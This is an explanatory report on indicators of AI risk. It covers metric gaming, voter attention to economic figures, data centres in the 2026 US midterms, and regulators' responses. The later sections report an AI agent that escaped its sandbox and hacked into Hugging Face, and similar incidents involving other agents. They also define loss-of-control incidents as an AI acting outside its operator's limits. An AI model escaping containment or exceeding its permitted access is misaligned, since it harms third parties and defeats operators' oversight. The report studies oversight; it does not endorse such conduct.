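# AI risk indicators for voters and regulators: which are noticed, timely and hard to game

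## What an indicator is and what it is asked to do

An indicator is a regularly published number or rating, such as an inflation index or air-quality rating, that stands for a condition that is hard to observe directly. Nearly everyone lacks the means to inspect AI systems themselves. An indicator of AI risk would give them a measure that changes when the danger does.

"Risk" here means what safety engineers mean by it: the probability and severity of harm to people. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this sense to a looser one in general management standards, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects. Risk in the narrower sense is hard to measure because nobody can count a probability, and a catastrophe that has not happened leaves no records. An AI risk indicator therefore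 counts something else, which people choose because it seems to rise and fall with the risk.

### The unemployment rate as an example

No office in the United States has a record of everyone who wants a job and lacks one. The government could cheaply count the people who claim unemployment benefits, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that those records cover only people who have applied. So since 1940 the government has run a monthly household survey, now called the *Current Population Survey*, which samples about 60,000 households, or roughly 110,000 people. The Census Bureau conducts the interviews, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the results to produce the national unemployment rate.

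AI indicators involve the same choice between existing records and a purpose-built survey. Existing records, such as a company's voluntary report of an accident with its AI system, are cheap but contain only what someone had a reason to file. A purpose-built survey or test costs money and needs an institution to run it, but the people who run it decide what to include.

### Attention, information and triggers

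People put indicators to three uses, and a number that serves one of them well may be poor at another.

One use of an indicator is to draw public attention. A single figure that voters can remember does this better than an accurate table of forty. Much of the public's attention goes to focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a problem onto the public or political agenda. A monthly figure lacks their drama, so it needs to be simple to get noticed.

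Regulators, unlike most voters, read long documents as part of their job and can ask follow-up questions, so a figure too dull for the news may still suit them well. They need to know which AI model a result is about, which danger it relates to and how large the margin of error is.

The most demanding use of an indicator is as a trigger, a value fixed in advance at which a named body must take a specified action. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar device, the "if-then commitment", which specifies actions to take once certain conditions are met. According to the report, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically take this form, setting out what the company will do when its models reach given levels of capability. They differ in the risks they cover, how they define the levels and what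 follows when a model reaches one. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

Fixing the threshold in advance matters because a body that chooses it after seeing the result can usually find a value that lets it do what it already wanted to do. Ziosi and colleagues include setting risk criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses a particular risk.

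The uses also differ in their consequences for companies. A company has a much stronger reason to care how the number comes out when the number is a trigger that can stop it from selling a product than when a bad result only leads to an embarrassing headline.

### Salience, lag, gaming and validity

*Salience* is how far the intended audience notices, understands and remembers an indicator. An indicator may be salient to a few hundred specialists but to no one else.

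*Lag* is the time from a change in the world to the publication of the number that shows it. The American survey of employers, for example, covers 131,000 businesses and government agencies and records jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the result on the third Friday after that week, which is quick for a survey of that size. But if a firm shuts the day after the pay period ends, its closure may not show up until the following month's figures, about seven weeks later. Publishing faster would shorten the wait for publication but not the wait for the next measurement, which can be longer.

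*Gaming* an indicator means changing its value without changing the condition it stands for. A city that moves its air monitor from a main road to a park games its air-quality rating, because the rating improves while the city's air stays the same.

An indicator also needs *validity*, which is how closely it tracks the risk it is meant to show. An indicator that is salient, quick and hard to game is still useless if it tracks the wrong thing. Validity can fail without anyone cheating. For example, some AI rules set their requirements by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, because more calculation is thought to make a model more capable. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also make a model more capable by letting it calculate for longer when it answers. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ more in capability than they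 used to, so compute thresholds may work less well.

Validity can also be poor from the start. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models, the kind of AI that produces text, were trained further to sound warm or empathetic. This training also made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a regulator who watched only those scores would have seen little sign of the problem.

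### Why pressure corrupts a number

Campbell's law is one of two formulations from the 1970s that are the standard references on gaming. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

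One of Campbell's examples was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had worked hard to corrupt the count, while politicians had made little use of census figures until shortly before he wrote. On this view, a measure may have a good reputation partly because little has depended on it so far. A respected research measure may therefore become less reliable once it is written into law.

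Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, came to a similar conclusion from monetary policy. Goodhart's law, as Goodhart (2006) restates it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", where the pressure comes from an attempt at control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation through the money supply. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a boom and bust in property prices would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

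An indicator tracks a condition because of how people happen to behave, and setting a target for it can change that behaviour. Children who know more arithmetic score higher on arithmetic tests. Once the score decides a school's budget, some schools will drill children on likely questions because that is an easier way to raise the score than teaching arithmetic. Scores then go up but become a weaker measure of how much arithmetic the children know. A similar problem in AI testing is data contamination, where a model's score comes out too high because its training data include the questions that testers later put to it, which can happen without any intent to cheat.

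In Goodhart's account, the authority that sets a target also wants to see it met. It may change its own behaviour, or tolerate manipulation that it notices, so that it can claim success. A regulator that has told the public to judge it by an indicator therefore no longer interprets that indicator neutrally.

Later writers have stretched the idea. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to any case in which people push a metric so far that pushing further does no good or does damage. The best-known wording, which the reposted account credits to Strathern in 1997, is that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", but this is stronger than the evidence supports. Goodhart wrote "will tend to", and according to the account, his law was a humorous line based on limited observation. Campbell called his own evidence mostly anecdotal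 and thought the census and the American cost-of-living index had resisted distortion fairly well. Metrics therefore have a strong tendency to become corrupted under pressure, but how strong seems to depend on who produces the number and who checks it.

### Capability, incidents and harm

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. There are few of them, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, an agent can book a flight instead of just suggesting one, as a chatbot would. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, which the developer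 or an outside body runs before or after release. Testers often run agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that restricts access to the internet or to files so that the agent's actions in the test have no effect outside.

Indicators of AI risk differ in what they count. Some measure *capability*, or what systems can do, for example whether an agent can break into a simulated company network inside a sandbox. Others count *incidents*, in which something goes wrong. It would be an incident if a criminal used that agent against a real hospital, or if the agent got out of its sandbox and reached the hospital's network by itself. Indicators of *harm* count the people hurt, which would include patients who suffered because the hospital had to cancel operations.

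Capability and harm can change independently. Capability may rise without an increase in harm because safeguards hold or nobody has yet tried the attack. Harm may also rise because more people use the systems, even if capability hasn't changed. So a high score on a dangerous-capability test doesn't prove there is danger in the world, nor does a year without casualties prove that the systems are safe.

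An incident count should include *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and *loss-of-control incidents*, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set, for instance by leaving a test environment. (Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for a much graver situation, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.) Any published count depends on how many incidents are detected and on the *disclosure rate*, the share of detected incidents that the organisation concerned reports. If companies disclose a larger share, the count rises even if the systems are no more dangerous than before.

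An indicator could count harms directly, since they are what people care about in the end. But Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks. Some harms are spread thinly over many people or appear only after a delay, and they can be hard to trace to an AI system.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the condition that people care about, and a lagging indicator changes after it. In economics, building permits tend to fall before a downturn, while unemployment tends to keep rising after the downturn has begun. Publication delay is a separate matter. A leading indicator gives no warning if it is published a year late, and a lagging indicator still trails events even if it is published immediately.

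If serious harm is the condition of interest, measures of capability are leading indicators and counts of harm are lagging ones. Incidents fall in between, since a near miss can warn of a worse event, while a successful attack may already be the harm. Capability measures give earlier warning but less certainty, because getting from "a system can do this" to "people will get hurt" takes a forecast, which can be disputed. Counts of harm are harder to dispute, but they rise only after the harm has occurred.

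Voters notice injured people and dramatic failures without any training, but those signs tend to come late. The early signs are technical, largely test results that mean little to outsiders, and the companies under scrutiny produce most of them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers don't disclose much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose during development and their models' results on internal tests. Leading companies also have more capable systems in house than the ones they release. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work because building a comparable model is prohibitively expensive. The best systems also improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to pass.

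Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because officials who act early may impose rules that do not work or do harm, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations and incident reporting. These should make more of the early evidence public, but they are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be. Until they prove themselves, the early indicators have a weakness, because a frontier developer that reports its own test results also has a product to sell and a regulator to satisfy. The unemployment rate was designed to avoid this problem, since households that answer the monthly survey gain nothing by shifting the national figure.

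## How voters notice and respond to indicators

Political scientists have long studied *economic voting*, the tendency of voters to reward incumbents when the economy does well and punish them when it does badly. Researchers know more about how voters respond to unemployment, inflation and growth than to almost any other indicators, so this research is the best available guide to how voters might respond to an indicator of AI risk.

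A change in the economy affects votes in several steps. People experience it themselves or hear about it in the news. They form a view of how the country is doing, decide whether someone in office is responsible, and weigh that against everything else they care about when they vote. Published numbers matter most in the middle steps, because they give journalists something to report and help people judge conditions they can't see themselves. The numbers matter less at the start, when people rely on what they see, and at the end, when party loyalty is strong.

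### What people see for themselves

Voters notice some changes before any statistic shows them. *How Do Macroeconomic Variables Affect Which Issues Voters Care About?* (Kerwood-McCall, 2025) compared Australian economic figures with Ipsos polling from November 2010 to September 2024. Each month, Ipsos asked roughly 1,000 adults to pick the three most important issues facing Australia from a list of 19. The share who picked unemployment ranged from 6% to almost 48% and closely followed the unemployment rate.

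The timing suggests that headlines were not the main reason. When Ipsos questioned people, the latest official unemployment rate was two months old. That rate accounted for 76% of the variation in their answers, while the rate for the month of the poll, which had not yet been published, accounted for 83%. Kerwood-McCall concludes that people were responding at least partly to what they saw around them. The difference is modest, and the pandemic could explain some of it, since in 2020 people could see closed shops well before the statistics came out.

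Voters also learn about the economy through their social networks. Kerwood-McCall describes Danish research by Alt and colleagues on job losses among people voters know only indirectly, such as friends of friends. Voters with more of these losses in their networks thought national unemployment was higher and were more likely to vote for left-wing parties.

Prices that people see frequently seem to have an outsized influence on how they predict inflation. Brassil and colleagues (2024) found that Australian households appear to give too much weight to past changes in certain prices, especially fuel. Petrol stations display their prices on large signs, and drivers buy the same product repeatedly, so they notice when it costs more. Food prices may have a similar effect, though this evidence is about fuel. Pollsters assume that voters know which way petrol prices are moving. The *National Pre-election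 Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely American voters in late October, asks early on whether petrol prices are rising or falling where the respondent lives.

People's experience can also stay bad after the official number improves. Australian inflation peaked at 7.8% in the year to December 2022 and then fell a long way, but the share of people naming the cost of living as a top issue stayed high. Kerwood-McCall suggests that they may have been reacting to the level of prices, which had not come back down, or mistaking lower inflation for lower prices. An indicator that reports only the rate of change can cause this confusion. If AI incidents doubled one year and rose by 5% the next, an official could truthfully announce a sharp slowdown while incidents were at more than twice their original level.

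Most people see petrol prices for themselves but have no direct experience of AI risk. Nobody can tell from daily life whether the newest model would help an attacker break into a hospital network. So people depend more on published information about AI risk and have less to check it against.

### Round numbers in the news

It is hard to show that news coverage moves votes, because a bad economy produces both gloomy coverage and unhappy voters. Garz and Martin (2020), in *Media Influence on Vote Choices*, avoided this problem by using round numbers. Suppose unemployment rises by 0.3 percentage points in two American states, from 5.7% to 6.0% in one and from 5.6% to 5.9% in the other. Their economies are in nearly the same condition, but only in the first can journalists write the headline that unemployment has hit 6%.

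Garz and Martin call it a *milestone* when the unemployment rate crosses a round number that it has not crossed in the previous six months. If two states have similar unemployment and a similar monthly change, which one crosses is largely chance. If their governors then do differently at the polls, the likely cause is the extra attention to the milestone, because economic conditions in the two states are about the same.

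The researchers counted print and online stories about unemployment in all 50 states over 211 months. When the unemployment rate crossed a round number, this increased the number of stories by about 9.5%, and the effect was about eight times larger in months with an election for governor. They also studied 195 elections between 1994 and 2018 in which a sitting governor ran again. Governors did 10 to 11 percentage points worse if the last unemployment rate released before the election had risen past a round number. They did about 4 to 6 points better if it had fallen past one, but that estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. When the rate had not crossed a round number, its latest change had no detectable relationship with the governor's vote.

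The direction of the effect is more credible than the ten-point estimate, which is suspiciously large. Garz and Martin cite an estimate that governors lose about six points when their state's unemployment rate doubles, and it would be odd if one headline number led to a bigger loss. Milestones just before an election are rare, so the estimates are compatible with a loss of about 3 to 20 points.

Garz and Martin think it implausible that voters react to the round number itself, without help from journalists, because most people don't know the figure well enough. In a survey they cite, most respondents were wrong about their own state's unemployment rate by more than five percentage points. Governors' approval ratings also responded to milestones only around elections, when the extra coverage was greatest. Similarly, an earlier study of school board elections by Berry and Howell found that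 voters responded strongly to pupils' test results when testing got a lot of media attention, but not when it got little.

A government could publish a good indicator of AI risk for years without affecting voters if journalists didn't consider it newsworthy.

### Judging the whole from a part

The way an agency presents a number affects the judgement people form from it. American presidential elections closely follow the economy of the election year, while the three years before it hardly matter. To find out why, Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, asked voters how they judged a president's economic record. Voters said they gave roughly equal weight to all four years, with a little extra for recent ones.

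In experiments, Healy and Lenz showed participants graphs of the economy during each year of a presidential term without naming the president. Participants consistently based their ratings on the fourth year. They rated the economy of Bill Clinton's first term well above that of Jimmy Carter's term, even though total growth was higher under Carter.

After more than two dozen studies, Healy and Lenz attribute much of voters' bias towards the final year of a term to how governments and the media report economic statistics. Reports concentrate on recent changes, so people who want to know about the whole term rely on those instead, apparently without noticing. When the researchers gave participants the total growth over the term, the bias disappeared.

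If an agency published AI incidents only as a monthly count, voters would probably judge a government by the last few months before the election. To counter this, the agency could print the total since the government took office next to the monthly figure, which would cost almost nothing. This may work less well in practice than in an experiment, where participants have to look at both numbers, because a newspaper can leave one out.

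Voters also have to combine several numbers. *Processing macroeconomic signals* (Christensen, Persson and Schwenk, 2025) reports survey experiments run in 2023 with about 3,000 people in each of the United States, Germany and Sweden. A third of the participants read about imaginary economies, each with a figure for growth, unemployment, inflation and the stock market. The researchers drew these figures at random from ranges based on the past 40 years, which let them separate the effects of indicators that normally move together. Participants then said how such an economy would affect their own finances and the country, and whether they would vote for the president or party responsible.

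The table gives each indicator's share of what all four together could predict about people's answers, as Christensen and colleagues calculated it.

| Indicator | Own finances | National economy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 49% | 33% | 46% |
| Growth | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Unemployment | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Stock market | 35% | 24% | 14% |

Inflation affected willingness to vote for the government much more than unemployment did, partly because the study varied inflation more. Participants saw inflation rates from 0% to 10%, while unemployment ranged only from a fall of two points to a rise of four. The effects of a one-point increase were much closer. Among people outside the labour market, for example, an extra point of inflation lowered willingness to vote for the government by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and an extra point of unemployment lowered it by 0.03. The researchers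 also think that the recent surge in living costs made inflation weigh more heavily than usual.

Other participants saw only one of the figures and had to guess how the rest had changed. They assumed that bad things go together, so when inflation was high they expected lower growth and higher unemployment, although economists often expect high inflation to accompany low unemployment. Similarly, a bad figure for AI-assisted fraud might make people more worried about losing control of AI systems, whether or not the two risks were related. That would increase the indicator's influence on public opinion.

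The experiment also shows that people who know little about politics respond much less to the same figures. Higher inflation lowered their view of their own finances by less than half as much as it did among the most knowledgeable participants. People have heard about inflation all their lives, so a technical AI figure would presumably get an even weaker response.

### Blame and party loyalty

Voters who think the country is doing badly must still decide whom to blame. Garz and Martin found that bad milestones had a clear effect on governors running for re-election, but no clear effect on the vote for the governor's party when they included elections in which the governor wasn't running. Voters seem to blame a person more readily than a party. Christensen and colleagues review research that points in a similar direction, finding that voters can assign blame more easily when one party governs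 alone than when several share power.

When an indicator covers AI as a whole, voters could blame the companies, the regulator, the president or nobody for a bad result. Figures for a named company or a named regulator's area of responsibility would make it easier for voters to decide whom to blame.

Party loyalty weakens the link between indicators and votes. Supporters of different parties can draw different conclusions from the same economy, which political scientists call the "partisan screen." Many voters also struggle to say whether unemployment rose or fell during a president's term, according to research that Garz and Martin cite. Publishing indicators more clearly might help voters who don't know the figures, but it would do less for those who know them and explain them away, or who accept them and still support their party.

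### What makes a number salient

The research points to five features that help a number get noticed, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The best evidence is for *round thresholds*, because Garz and Martin could compare near-identical economies on either side of one. Thresholds also need a *regular release*, since the public can't see a number cross one unless someone keeps publishing it. The crossing also has to be news, and the effect on coverage was smaller when Garz and Martin included crossings that came soon after a previous crossing of the same threshold. Journalists would probably also lose interest in an AI indicator that hovered around its threshold.

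*Personal contact* helps people notice a condition without relying on the news, as the Australian findings on unemployment and fuel suggest. Having *someone to blame* gives them a way to act on it. That a *familiar unit* helps is more of an inference. People understand the price of a tank of petrol or the loss of a job, but a score on a test of AI systems means little to those who have never seen the test.

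Designers of AI indicators can choose the release date and thresholds, and can often express the result in a more familiar unit, but they can do little to give people direct experience of the risk. Round thresholds are also likely to attract gaming, because a company that knows 10% will make headlines has a reason to report 9.9%.

### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections for Congress and many state governorships in November 2026 showed that the part of AI voters had noticed was data centres, the large buildings full of computers used to train and run AI models.

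*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Most voters (76%) said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

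These are probably the same finding. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) attributes the exit polls to SSRS, a polling firm working for a consortium of American media organisations. Sampling error is a minor concern, since ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists about 79,500 respondents. It is less clear what the answers mean, because another pollster found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote.

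### How the question changes the answer

Both results can be right. The exit poll let people rate each issue separately, so voters could call data centres crucial along with several other issues, and many evidently did. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or a major factor, according to Asianet Newsable, and majorities of women, Latinos and young voters called it crucial, according to CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). People asked what drove their vote tend to name their main reason. A voter who cares a lot about data centres but slightly more about grocery prices is then not counted under AI.

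This effect can be strong even when people may choose three issues. In the Australian poll, about 20% picked unemployment in the decade before the pandemic, compared with an average of 9.5% afterwards. Part of the drop came from a fall in unemployment itself, but Kerwood-McCall also found that worry about the cost of living pushed unemployment off people's lists. People could be as worried about jobs as before and still stop choosing unemployment because three other issues now worried them more.

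The two American results also differ in subject. Nazzaro and Frazin say the exit-poll question was about data centres, while CBS News writes of "AI data centers". Someone who opposes a data centre because of noise or electricity bills might rate data centres as crucial without thinking of AI as a political issue. So the 23% can't be read as the share of voters worried about AI risk.

Headlines then overstated the result. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) states in its subheading that a majority of voters called data centres "a top issue" for them. The exit poll showed only that a majority called data centres crucial or a major factor. CBS News, reporting on the same election, wrote that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

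Both numbers also need caution because people are poor at explaining their own votes. The voters Healy and Lenz studied believed they were judging a president's whole term, but they mostly judged its last year. The reasons people give for their votes reflect what is on their minds but may not be what changed their votes.

### What the results add

Election results don't rely on self-reporting, but they have other problems. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning with hard-line positions on data centres. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator with ads that called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

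Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptics) to 5 (boosters). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by publication were boosters. But Republicans in Congress generally leaned towards supporting data centres, and it was a bad year for the party, so many of the losers would have been boosters whatever voters thought of AI. To find an effect of AI policy, one would have to compare boosters with sceptical Republicans in equally close races.

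Other causes clearly affected the vote. CBS News calls the election a referendum on President Trump and reports that most voters found inflation a hardship. The poll results on data centres also show party loyalty. According to CBS News, most people who identified as Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet as a group they voted mostly for Republican candidates.

Local ballot measures show voters' views on data centres more clearly than candidate races do, because voters could oppose a data centre without abandoning their party. Nazzaro and Frazin write that data centres lost overwhelmingly where they were on the ballot, and by one count opponents won 40 of 41 local contests. These places were not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Voters also did not have to weigh data centres against the cost of living, as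 they did when choosing a senator. The results strongly suggest that people in these places disliked data centres, but they are weak evidence of how much the issue affected other races.

### Why a building beats an abstract risk

Data centres have several features that make voters notice an indicator. People can see the building, or the field where a company wants to put it. They can connect it, rightly or wrongly, with a familiar number on their electricity bill. They also know whom to blame, because a council or state agency has to approve construction.

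The governor's race in Texas shows how much this last feature can matter. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going through. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, attacked the move as a pause "in name only", and she won. Nazzaro and Frazin's account shows how a permit gave Hinojosa a specific decision to attack and a governor who was answerable for it, though it doesn't prove that the permits caused Abbott's defeat.

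Voters have much less to see or vote on when the risk is that an AI system will help someone make a weapon, or act outside the limits its operator set. There is no site to visit, and most of the people who made the relevant decisions work for companies and never stand for election. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress also held similar views on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter worried about AI safety therefore had no obvious party to vote for, unlike many voters worried about a local data centre.

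Some opposition to data centres may express broader worries. Nazzaro and Frazin call data centres one of the few tangible representations of AI. They quote Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and thinks data centres stand for people's fears of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. Steinhauser has an interest in this reading, but it fits the economic experiments, in which people tended to let one piece of bad news affect their judgement of everything else.

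The number of data centres would be a poor measure of AI risk, although voters would easily understand it and certainly notice it. A dangerous model can run in a data centre far from any voter, and a new one can be used for harmless work. The count could also fall because local opposition had moved construction elsewhere, with no change in what AI systems can do.

### Did concern rise during 2026?

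A poll by the public-opinion research centre AP-NORC and an energy institute at the University of Chicago found that Americans had become more concerned about AI's effects on the environment over the past year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported the result in September.

Opposition to local data centres is harder to track. A Gallup poll in May, cited by Newsweek, found that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their own community. In the November exit poll, the figure was 76%. The six-point difference could easily come from the wording of the question or from who answered, rather than from a rise in opposition, because Gallup surveyed Americans in general and the exit poll covered only people who voted.

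Neither comparison shows whether the loss-of-control incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 made people more worried about AI. Environmental concern is a separate subject, and a change over a whole year could have begun long before the summer. Measuring the incidents' effect would have required asking the same question about AI risk shortly before and shortly after them, and no known polls did this. A monthly question in fixed wording, like those Ipsos asks in Australia, would have shown any large jump within weeks.

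## How regulators notice and respond

An indicator can reach regulators without making headlines, but regulators receive far more reports than they have time to read. A governor or legislator who takes up AI this month puts something else off. Political scientists call the process by which some problems get official attention *agenda-setting*, and they have found that a problem's size only partly explains whether it gets that attention.

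### Three accounts of official attention

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described how officials come to see a condition as a problem. They may notice an indicator, usually because it has changed. A focusing event, such as a plane crash, may force them to pay attention. Or they may get feedback on programmes they already run, through complaints, evaluations or overspending.

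Kingdon thought that an indicator needs someone to argue that it shows a problem, and that a focusing event seldom holds attention for long unless it confirms an existing worry. Even then, policy tends to change only when a recognised problem coincides with a ready-made proposal and a favourable political mood. He called this brief opportunity a *policy window*. On this account, a slowly rising number rarely prompts officials to act by itself, but it affects how they interpret the next event.

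In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to neglect supervising government agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, from "fire alarms", in which it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot trouble and complain. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because other people do most of the searching and legislators get credit for helping those who complain.

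A regulator that oversees companies has the same choice between patrols and fire alarms. A slow rise in an indicator sets off a fire alarm only if it comes with harm to someone who knows the cause and can complain. A company can raise the alarm when another company's AI agent breaks into its servers. But there is no victim yet while a model in a laboratory is steadily getting better at breaking into servers, so officials will learn of the improvement only through a patrol or a whistleblower.

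Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), described long periods in which a small group of specialists handles an issue and little changes, followed by abrupt shifts when outsiders start to see the issue differently. Their later book, *The Politics of Attention* (2005), attributed this pattern to limited attention. Governments underreact to a signal for years while the mismatch between policy and reality grows, then correct it all at once. Changes in American federal budgets fit this account, since most are tiny and a few are huge, with fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would predict. A slowly rising indicator would therefore prompt almost no response for a long time, then one out of proportion to its latest change.

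All three accounts suggest that officials will respond late to a gradual trend, but they imply different remedies. Kingdon's account supports preparing proposals before an event, and McCubbins and Schwartz's supports giving more people the information and standing to complain. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the best remedy is probably a trigger, because it commits officials to a response before pressure builds.

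### California from July to November 2026

California already had a law on frontier AI when the incidents of 2026 came to light. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. In 2025 he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

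On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped a sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Officials were soon dealing with similar incidents involving Anthropic's agents.

The first joint response from legislators came on 4 September. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' AI safety laws, called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". They asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

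About a week later, Newsom signed two laws that set up a system of independent organisations and auditors to assess AI models. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, long before the July disclosures. Neither law requires companies to use the assessors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought forward the timetable for both laws and asked state agencies for further proposals by 16 November. The subjects included placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The order did not require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes. Several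 of the order's ideas came from the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, so the proposals were ready when the policy window opened, as Kingdon's account would predict. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named the advisers on 23 September.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, after serving the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. Bonta relied on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so he did not have to wait for a new AI law. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits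 from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

The proposals Newsom had ordered came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but legislators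 were not due back until 7 December.

California had a lawsuit and a list of recommendations 120 days after OpenAI's announcement, but no step in this sequence had yet imposed a new safety duty on frontier developers. That is fast for a government, though several new AI models can come out in that time.

### Responses elsewhere

The federal government faced the same incidents and chose a voluntary approach. CalMatters reports that President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

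On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it would be wrong to infer from the confirmation date that the attack prompted the inquiry.

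The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models, and to fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. The Commission can ask without waiting for an accident or a complaint, which makes these requests a form of police patrol, although officials still have to know which questions to ask.

Governor Abbott of Texas could announce his August pause on data-centre permits quickly because the state already issued those permits. Officials tend to act where they already have authority, so they may not regulate the most dangerous part of AI first.

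### Did incidents or capability trends move officials?

California's officials gave the incidents as a reason for acting. The lawmakers' letter, the governor's order and the lawsuit all refer to the Hugging Face attack, and the order proposed a reporting rule that would cover similar attacks. Newsom rejected a kill switch in 2024, when critics could call the danger hypothetical, but he took up the idea within two months of OpenAI's announcement.

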